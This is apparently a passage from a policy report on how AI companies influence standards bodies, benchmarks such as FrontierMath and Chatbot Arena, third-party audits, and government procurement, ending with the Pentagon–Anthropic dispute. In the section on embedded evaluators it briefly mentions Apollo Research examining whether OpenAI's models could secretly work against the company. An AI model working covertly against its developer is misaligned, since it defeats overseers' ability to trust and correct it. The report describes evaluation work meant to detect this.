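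Companies can still influence NIST by commenting more often and in more detail than anyone else, and by lending it expertise it lacks. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but lawmakers give it legal effect by referring to it in legislation. A Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, offers a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. NIST also writes early drafts for private standards bodies to develop, including one on how to test AI systems. Through these drafts, a suggestion made to NIST can end up in a standard that SC 42 later adopts.

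In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government and told it to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI also tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools.

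CAISI's mandate creates a risk that counting company employees on standards committees would miss. If a CAISI official argued in an international committee for less demanding wording on test records, she would be acting within that mandate, and Google or OpenAI would benefit without sending anyone.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

Some standards for agents now come from a body that AI companies founded. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block created the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to data and tools. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed an agent called goose.

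Member companies pay for the foundation. At launch, its top-tier members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight included no consumer group or government, and five of them also belong to the network of investors, suppliers and developers described earlier. The funders' board decides how to spend the money, while each project's maintainers, the engineers who approve changes to its code, decide technical questions. MCP's maintainers kept their roles when Anthropic handed over the protocol.

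Anthropic had a head start with MCP because it designed the protocol around its own needs and published it in November 2024, a year before the foundation existed. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025, which suggests that they did not think it put them at a serious disadvantage. The software and the discussions about it are public, and under its licence anyone can copy the protocol and develop a separate version, including a company that dislikes MCP's direction. That right becomes less useful as more tools depend on the common version, and it does little for people who don't build AI products but are affected by how agents behave.

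### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU regulated the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude before standards for them were ready. The AI Act provides for a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed independent chairs to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

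Developers had better access than most of these participants. They attended dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that other groups were absent. In a later report, it and the German campaign group LobbyControl accused technology companies of lobbying the Commission to weaken the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes the report's conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

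The counts show who could speak to the chairs but not what the chairs did with what they heard, and the groups that compiled the counts campaign against corporate lobbying. The chairs also needed information that developers had, such as how long a safety test takes and which tests give unreliable results. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver argued that the code would make mostly non-European companies deal with risks that they were "uniquely placed to address".

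The finished code appeared in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal makes it unlikely that the companies simply wrote the code to suit them all, but the text may still suit some developers better than others. Meta had released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, and a duty to monitor how a model is used after release is much harder to meet when thousands of strangers run it on their own machines. Companies that sell access through their own servers could accept such a duty with little difficulty.

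Test records raise the same problem of interpretation under the EU's GPAI Code of Practice as under a standard. One commitment in the code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still examining how developers should interpret this commitment, and identified the part on assigning responsibilities as the one most in need of clarification. Developers have a strong interest in the answer because the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

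### Rules against capture

Most standards bodies have rules on openness, balance, consensus and appeals. Openness means that anyone affected can take part, which in practice favors those who can afford to, as the steel companies showed.

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, limits each category of interest to a third of the seats on committees that write safety standards. This balance rule doesn't apply to JTC 21. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, companies held 38% of the places excluding consultancies and 55% including them, so the sample would have exceeded the limit either way. The rule also doesn't cover which members attend or do the drafting. JTC 21 relies on national bodies to balance the interests in their own mirror committees, some of which are at least as lopsided.

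Consensus at ISO requires the absence of sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity. This protects a minority that keeps objecting, but it also lets a determined company slow down a standard it dislikes. The convenor has to judge when an objection has been answered, and members who disagree can appeal, usually through their national body. Appeals are a limited safeguard because appeal boards tend to ask whether anyone broke a rule, as Indian Head's failed appeal shows.

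Standards bodies use patent rules to deal with participants that steer a standard towards technology they own. ISO and IEC ask participants to disclose relevant patents and ask the owners whether they will license them on reasonable terms. If an owner refuses, the standard must not depend on the patent. In 1996 the FTC acted against Dell, whose representative had certified that a computer standard infringed none of Dell's patents. Dell had then demanded payment from companies that used the standard. Patent rules suit standards for chips and data formats better than a clause on test records, because a company that writes such a clause to its own advantage rarely benefits through a patent.

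The threat of an antitrust lawsuit is a stronger deterrent in the United States, where successful plaintiffs receive triple damages, than in Europe. In 2004 Congress limited this to single damages for standards bodies that notify the government of their work, but companies that manipulate the process do not get this protection. A plaintiff still has to prove an agreement to restrain competition and a loss caused by that agreement. Seven employees of one company who argue for the same wording in seven delegations have probably not broken any law.

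Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because such a rule would bar AI companies from the committee and deprive it of their expertise. That is a fair objection to excluding people with conflicts, but not to disclosing the conflicts, which Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted. An engineer known to work for Microsoft can still explain how to test a model, and a consultant who names her client loses only the appearance of neutrality. The Commission also objected that it doesn't have the information. CEN and CENELEC's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

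The European Ombudsman investigates complaints against EU institutions and can recommend changes but can't impose them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies disclose more. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026), she called on the Commission to act.

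### Whether an AI standard has favoured a participant

No public evidence shows that a company put text into an AI standard that then harmed a competitor. Besides counting members, Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence covers the Microsoft editor, the push for ISO/IEC 42001 and the definition of risk, and the Commission independently confirmed that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. But the text the American companies preferred was not adopted, and it would have helped every company that had organised its work around ISO standards, including Microsoft's competitors. It would mainly have hurt the people the AI Act protects. Large technology companies may want lighter rules more than they want to use the rules against one another.

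EN 18286 is too new for anyone to have compared its costs for small and large sellers. Sellers don't have to comply with the corresponding part of the law until December 2027 at the earliest.

Some of the evidence is missing because it is secret. Hydrolevel's case depended on a letter that it learned about from a former customer, and Indian Head's case depended on a crowd that everybody in the hall could see. In JTC 21, the equivalent evidence would be in the comments on each draft, which record the changes people wanted and what the committee decided. Together with the names of the commenters' employers, they would show whether the sentence on test records came from a company that sells storage for test records. The Commission says it must refuse to release such preparatory documents because this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

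## Who pays for benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It can decide sales as a technical standard does, although no committee votes on it and no law requires developers to take part. If a bank considers only the five highest-scoring models, the developer of the sixth loses the sale. Regulators rely on such tests too. Illinois will require large developers to define the point at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and developers mostly use test scores to judge whether a model has reached it.

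A developer can bias a benchmark in its favor without changing the scoring rule. If it pays for the tasks, it can ask for the kind its models do well. If it sees the answers early, it can train on them or use them to choose between versions of its model. If it gets unlimited private attempts, it can publish only the best result.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have appeared in models' training data. A month later OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%.

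Epoch AI revealed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only around the time of that announcement, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch AI had not disclosed the funding to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The writer believed most people had assumed that only Epoch AI would see the answers.

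Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written consent to show the problems to another developer, such as Google. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

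OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Even if it kept its word, it could have used them to compare versions of o3.

The 50 withheld solutions make some cheating detectable. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the problems without cheating and has also memorised 60 of the 250 solutions its developer holds. It would solve those 60 and a fifth of the other 240, or 36% of all 300 problems, but only about 20% of the 50 whose solutions are withheld. The withheld set did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's result. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's figure but said the institute "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test.

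The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the December version was a different model that probably had more computing time for each question, and the set of problems had changed in between. But the result shows why buyers should wait for someone other than the developer to run the test.

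Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they start work, and to publish those terms from the outset. OpenAI then paid for a harder set of 50 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 20 of them. OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned. Epoch AI had approached several other funders first, so without OpenAI's money the benchmark might have been smaller or might not have existed.

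### Chatbot Arena

FrontierMath has right answers, but Chatbot Arena has only votes. A visitor to the site types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns millions of such choices into scores. The gap between two scores gives the chance that a voter prefers the higher-ranked model:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

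A lead of 17 points means winning 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on the site in the run-up to the launch of Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could test many versions under false names and release only the best, and the other scores never appeared. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had done this. Many of the researchers, including Singh, work for Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking.

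To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The identical copies scored differently by chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a company entered 27 identical copies, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

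Arena, as the operators now call themselves, objected that the copies' margins overlapped, so the result showed only ordinary statistical noise. It added that luck fades as new votes arrive, and estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Arena was right that luck fades, since a model that collects 1,000 votes in private and 9,000 after its release keeps about a tenth of its lucky start. It was probably also right that the paper's estimate of a gain of about 100 points was too high. That estimate comes from a simulation and depends on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Elsewhere the paper gives about 50 points for twice as many versions.

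But new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing between versions that really differ. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but that is true only if Arena's voters want what other users want. Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 suggests that their preferences can differ. It ranked second, but Meta had customised it to please human voters and had not released that version. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Arena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Willison, a software developer, also criticised the operators' first reply to the paper for ignoring the unpublished scores, which would have shown the public how good each company's other attempts were.

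Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena's data is distributed. When a model takes part in a contest, its developer receives the visitor's question. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model, not a person, judges the answers. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results closely track Arena's.

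Arena also disputed the paper's figure for open models, putting their share at 40.9% instead of 8.8%. The gap is mostly due to definitions, since the paper's 8.8% counts only models whose makers publish everything. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

Both sides were partly right about whether the private tests were secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, first published in March 2024, already allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously. But in their reply, the operators promised to state explicitly that a company could test several versions, which suggests the policy had not made this clear.

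The late October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets any company test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. If the company then releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is stricter than the operators' first proposal, which was to mark scores only if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A company that lists a model shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same one, and Arena publishes a list of the models it retires. Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendations, which were to publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time.

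Arena has also become a business whose customers include the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it sells evaluations to AI developers and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its work to improve their models. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, its annualised revenue rose from $30 million to $100 million by June. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led its latest funding round. Lightspeed is a large investor in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI. There is no evidence that paying customers rank higher, and voters don't know which model they are judging, but Arena decides which models to show most often and which private tests to allow.

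### What financial auditors may not do

A benchmark scores a model, while an audit checks whether a company does what it has promised or what the law requires. The best-known audits are of company accounts. A listed American company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor risks losing a client if it finds fault. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that its auditor had failed to report.

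Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their own auditors, but auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor, and a public board inspects the audit firms. Other rules forbid auditors to own a client's shares or go into business with it. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.

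Evidence from before the reform was less alarming than Enron's case. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 American companies in financial distress and found no significant link between how much auditors earned from a client and their willingness to warn that it might fail. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than the loss of fees. But every company in the sample paid its own auditor, so the study could not show what auditors would have written if someone else had paid them.

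The result transfers poorly to AI. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can do without any one of them, but an organisation that tests frontier models has perhaps half a dozen to choose from. An AI evaluator's mistakes are also harder to expose. A bankruptcy reveals a bad financial audit, but evaluators can't yet predict well how a model will behave outside a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much beyond "the specific settings" of the test.

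### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois passed the first American law to require audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety provisions, which include following its own published safety plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. An early draft had so few requirements for auditors that Senate Republican leader John Curran saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being one, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added more requirements.

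The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It may not make the payment depend on the result, or hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The auditor must see unredacted documents, but the developer can make it read them on the premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had. The developer has 30 days to publish the report and can remove trade secrets and security details first.

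The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is uncertain whether a large consulting contract does. The clause also covers only direct links between the auditor and the developer. If Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, owned part of an audit firm, that firm could still audit Anthropic, because the firm and Anthropic would own no part of each other.

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September. One of them, SB 813, tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". According to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but their payment may not depend on the result. Without the market-rate rule, a developer could reward a friendly auditor by overpaying it. The organisations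 must also be operationally independent of the developer and report changes in their funding every year. SB 813 does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Its rule on conflicts of interest is broader than the one in Illinois. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They also may not discuss a job with the company while they are working on its audit. Financial auditors face a stricter rule on job talks, whereas an AI auditor could apparently start them the day after signing the report.

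### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's and publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

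Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a developer should do this work. A financial auditor with a similar joint venture would have to give up either the venture or the audit.

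The right to publish was the hardest point to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. This rule gives Anthropic more control over new evaluators, who have the least bargaining power.

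On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged legal advice, and they generally can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can remove passages in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

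Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

OpenAI was slower, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In October it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied this.

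Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could work against the company in secret, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that access based on what each evaluation needs falls short of what Altman promised in September.

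METR now has access to confidential information from two competitors. Its team at Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's findings. Cloud providers need a similar firewall, and neither kind can make people forget what they have learned. But METR has no model of its own to improve with the information.

### Indirect ties to the same companies

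An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on that developer. METR has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to their models and credits for running them. Every evaluator also needs access to the next model, which a developer can refuse without giving a reason.

Cloud credits can create a less visible link between an evaluator and a developer's investor. Suppose Amazon gives an evaluator with a $10 million budget $3 million of free computing, and the evaluator then finds a serious fault in Anthropic's Claude. If the report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, Amazon's stake in the company would lose about $2 billion. The evaluator would know that Amazon owned the stake and would decide on next year's credits, so Amazon would not have to threaten anyone.

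Grants can also create conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, has also given generously to nonprofits that study AI safety. Donors like him often support this work because they worry about AI, which probably makes them more willing than a cloud company to fund evaluations that may have unfavorable results. An evaluator that depends on one such donor should still disclose this when it reports on Anthropic.

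An evaluator may also be partly owned by a competitor of the company it examines. Anthropic bought a small stake in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire will now study the internals of OpenAI's models. The Illinois rule would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but would apparently let it audit OpenAI. Similarly, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI after the US AI Safety Institute had selected it as its first independent evaluator.

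An evaluator can protect itself from some of this by taking small amounts of money from many sources, but it can't get access to Claude from more than one company. A legal right to examine the models would make it more independent than another grant would.

### Pooled funding, assignment and disclosure

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. The study covered 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of them, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed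 several things at once, so the improvement may have come partly from the repeated measurements.

Pooled funding would be harder in frontier AI. If five developers paid equally into a fund, each would still supply 20% of the money and could stop paying if it disliked a report. A compulsory fee proportional to revenue would prevent developers from withdrawing their money. American listed companies already pay a compulsory fee to fund the board that inspects their auditors, although it is based on market value, not revenue.

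Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors, and only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Reuters reports that the developers have discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, four evaluators could cover at most four developers at a time, and an evaluator who moved to a new developer would bring knowledge of the previous one. The public body that assigned the auditors would need its own experts. CAISI has some, but the Commerce Department has also told it to be the industry's main point of contact. Neither Illinois nor California has given a public body the power to assign auditors.

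Disclosure is cheaper than other remedies and has made the most progress. Illinois will require auditors to list their conflicts, and California will require the organisations it recognises to report changes in funding. Both laws leave readers to decide how much a conflict should lower their trust in a result. The timing of disclosure also matters. If Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's access to the answers when it announced the FrontierMath benchmark, buyers could have asked for a test on problems withheld from OpenAI before they relied on o3's score.

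## Conflicts of interest in government contracts

Governments buy AI from the companies that advise them on it. A department that wants a language model may need a developer to explain what such models can do before it knows what to ask for, and it may later need the same developer to tell it whether the model works. Under American procurement law, a contractor has an organisational conflict of interest when its other work or interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over other bidders.

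### The conflicts that procurement rules name

In December 2022 Congress told regulators to update their rules on three kinds of conflict, according to the law firm Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. *Biased ground rules* arise when a company helps to write the requirements for a contract and then bids for it, because it can tailor the requirements to its own product's strengths. A company has *unequal access to information* if its government work gives it useful information that other bidders can't see, such as a budget. *Impaired objectivity* arises when a company has to judge its own work or a competitor's.

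The long-standing rules are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases. They require the contracting officer, who signs for the government, to look for conflicts before choosing a supplier. The officer can avoid a conflict by barring the company from one of the two jobs involved. For example, a company that writes the full specification for a product generally can't supply that product until the first production contract has ended. But the rule exempts companies that help write specifications as industry representatives under government supervision, which is how AI developers usually contribute to test methods.

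The officer can also accept a mitigation plan, in which the company proposes ways to limit the conflict. The company might give the sensitive task to a subcontractor with nothing to gain, share what it has learned with all bidders, or put a firewall between two teams.

A firewall helps with unequal access to information but does almost nothing for impaired objectivity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders, explained why in a 1995 decision on military health insurance. A company that helped to judge the bids had a sister company on the winning team. Even if a firewall had kept employees from learning about the sister company's bid, they could still have known which result would make money for the group.

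If none of this works, the head of the agency or a senior delegate can waive the rule in writing when applying it would harm the government's interests. An agency might do so if only three companies could build the model it needed and all three had a conflict.

Regulators have tried twice to replace these rules. A 2011 proposal would have let officials accept a risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, but the government withdrew it in 2021, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, published another proposal in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It would move the rules from the part on contractors' qualifications to the part on improper business practices. The council reasoned that conflicts have more to do with business conduct than with a company's competence, according to the law firm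 Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*.

The Trump administration then ordered the whole regulation rewritten. According to GovWin IQ's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2025), agencies could use the new text immediately, and formal rulemaking was to start in October 2025. But Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the rewritten part on business practices leaves out the conflict proposal, which the council intends to address in a separate rule.

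The overhaul therefore did not supply the guidance that Congress wanted on contractors' relationships with other companies. Contracting officers need that guidance for AI because the old rules give them little help in deciding whether Amazon's nonvoting 14.6% stake in Anthropic should disqualify Amazon from evaluating Claude or a competitor of Claude.

### One company with all three conflicts

A department that wants a model to sort benefit claims might hire a company to advise on the test that bidders must pass. That company might also sell its own model and host a rival's on its government cloud. Amazon already has two of these three roles, since it sells Nova and hosts Claude.

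The company's model sorts 90% of claims correctly and takes two seconds for each. The rival's model sorts 94% correctly but takes three seconds. The company's model gets 100 points for speed and the rival's gets 67. If speed counts for 5% of the total and accuracy for the rest, the rival wins by 92.6 points to 90.5. If speed counts for 20%, the company wins by 92 to 88.5. The company wins whenever speed counts for more than about 11%, and an adviser could defend either 5% or 20% in good faith. A contracting officer who noticed the conflict would probably let the company advise or bid, but not both.

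Hosting the rival's model gives the company different advantages. It can see which other agencies use the model and how heavily, though a firewall could keep this information from its sales team. The rival also has to cover the company's hosting fee in its bid, so the company partly sets the price it has to beat. A firewall can't remove this pricing advantage, and none of the three categories quite covers it.

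Now suppose the rival wins, and the company has to test each new version before the department can use it. On the assumptions used earlier for cloud investors (a 50% profit margin, a 20% resale fee and a 14% stake in the rival), the company earns $50 on $100 of its own sales and $27 on $100 of the rival's. It would therefore gain $23 on every $100 of sales if a bad test result made the department switch to its product. Its stake in the rival would have to reach 60% for it to earn the same either way. The safest remedy is for somebody else to do the tests.

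The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that both the cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before the military uses it, and that Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises the tests. When Amazon runs these tests, it is evaluating a model made by a competitor in which it owns shares. The Pentagon's own tests reduce the risk of an unfair result, because the Pentagon can compare Amazon's findings with its own.

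### What the government has bought

In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received a similar award in June, and Google and xAI received theirs in July. The government can spend far less than an agreement's ceiling. When the department announced OpenAI's award, it committed only about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling.

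| Agreement | Ceiling | Amount committed or charged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, defence AI, June 2025 | $200m | About $2m at signing |
| Anthropic, Google and xAI, defence AI, July 2025 | $200m each | – |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, defence cloud, December 2022 | $9bn shared | Depends on each order |
| ChatGPT and Claude for federal agencies, August 2025 | – | $1 per agency for a year |
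| Gemini for federal agencies, August 2025 | – | $0.47 per agency |
| Grok for federal agencies, September 2025 | – | $0.42 per agency for 18 months |

A dash means the announcement gave no figure. The last three rows are deals with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government. At those prices, the companies were paying for access to officials while they decided what they needed, and an agency that has used one model for a year may well write its next requirements around it.

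The defence awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR's conflict-of-interest rules do not apply to these agreements unless the two sides write in similar terms. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can award the production contract without a second competition. So a developer can spend two years helping the military work out what it wants from AI and then receive the contract to supply it. Congress accepted this risk to attract technology companies that would otherwise avoid government work.

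People also move between the government and AI companies. In June 2025, days before OpenAI's award was announced, the Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, as part-time officers to advise it. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead for national security strategy was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Both appointments are lawful, and OpenAI must have begun negotiating its award well before the Army's announcement. The usual safeguard is a federal law that forbids officials to work on matters affecting their own finances. It would cover Weil's OpenAI shares during his Army service, but not what he learned there.

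The $200 million ceilings understate how much the government could spend on these models, because agencies also buy them through other companies. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors build Claude into their own products. OpenAI's models reach agencies through Microsoft's government cloud. An agency that uses a model this way may be spending under a cloud company's contract, and the award need not name the developer.

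### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Claude was well established in the government before the dispute. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of checks, and Claude had the highest cloud security authorisation for unclassified work. Anthropic's contracts with its defence partners allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

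In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

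Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to force it to provide its services without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, noted that the first threat implied that Anthropic was dangerous, while the second implied that it was indispensable.

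Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

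The Pentagon argued that elected officials, not companies, decide how the military uses what it buys. Michael also said that in December Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officers called the company in real time, which would have given it a say in operations. In another incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael argued that a company in open conflict with the Pentagon might tamper with its model.

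Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that decide to kill without human involvement, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the military has installed a model, Anthropic can't see the military's questions, change the model or switch it off. The government then argued instead that the danger lay in future versions. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

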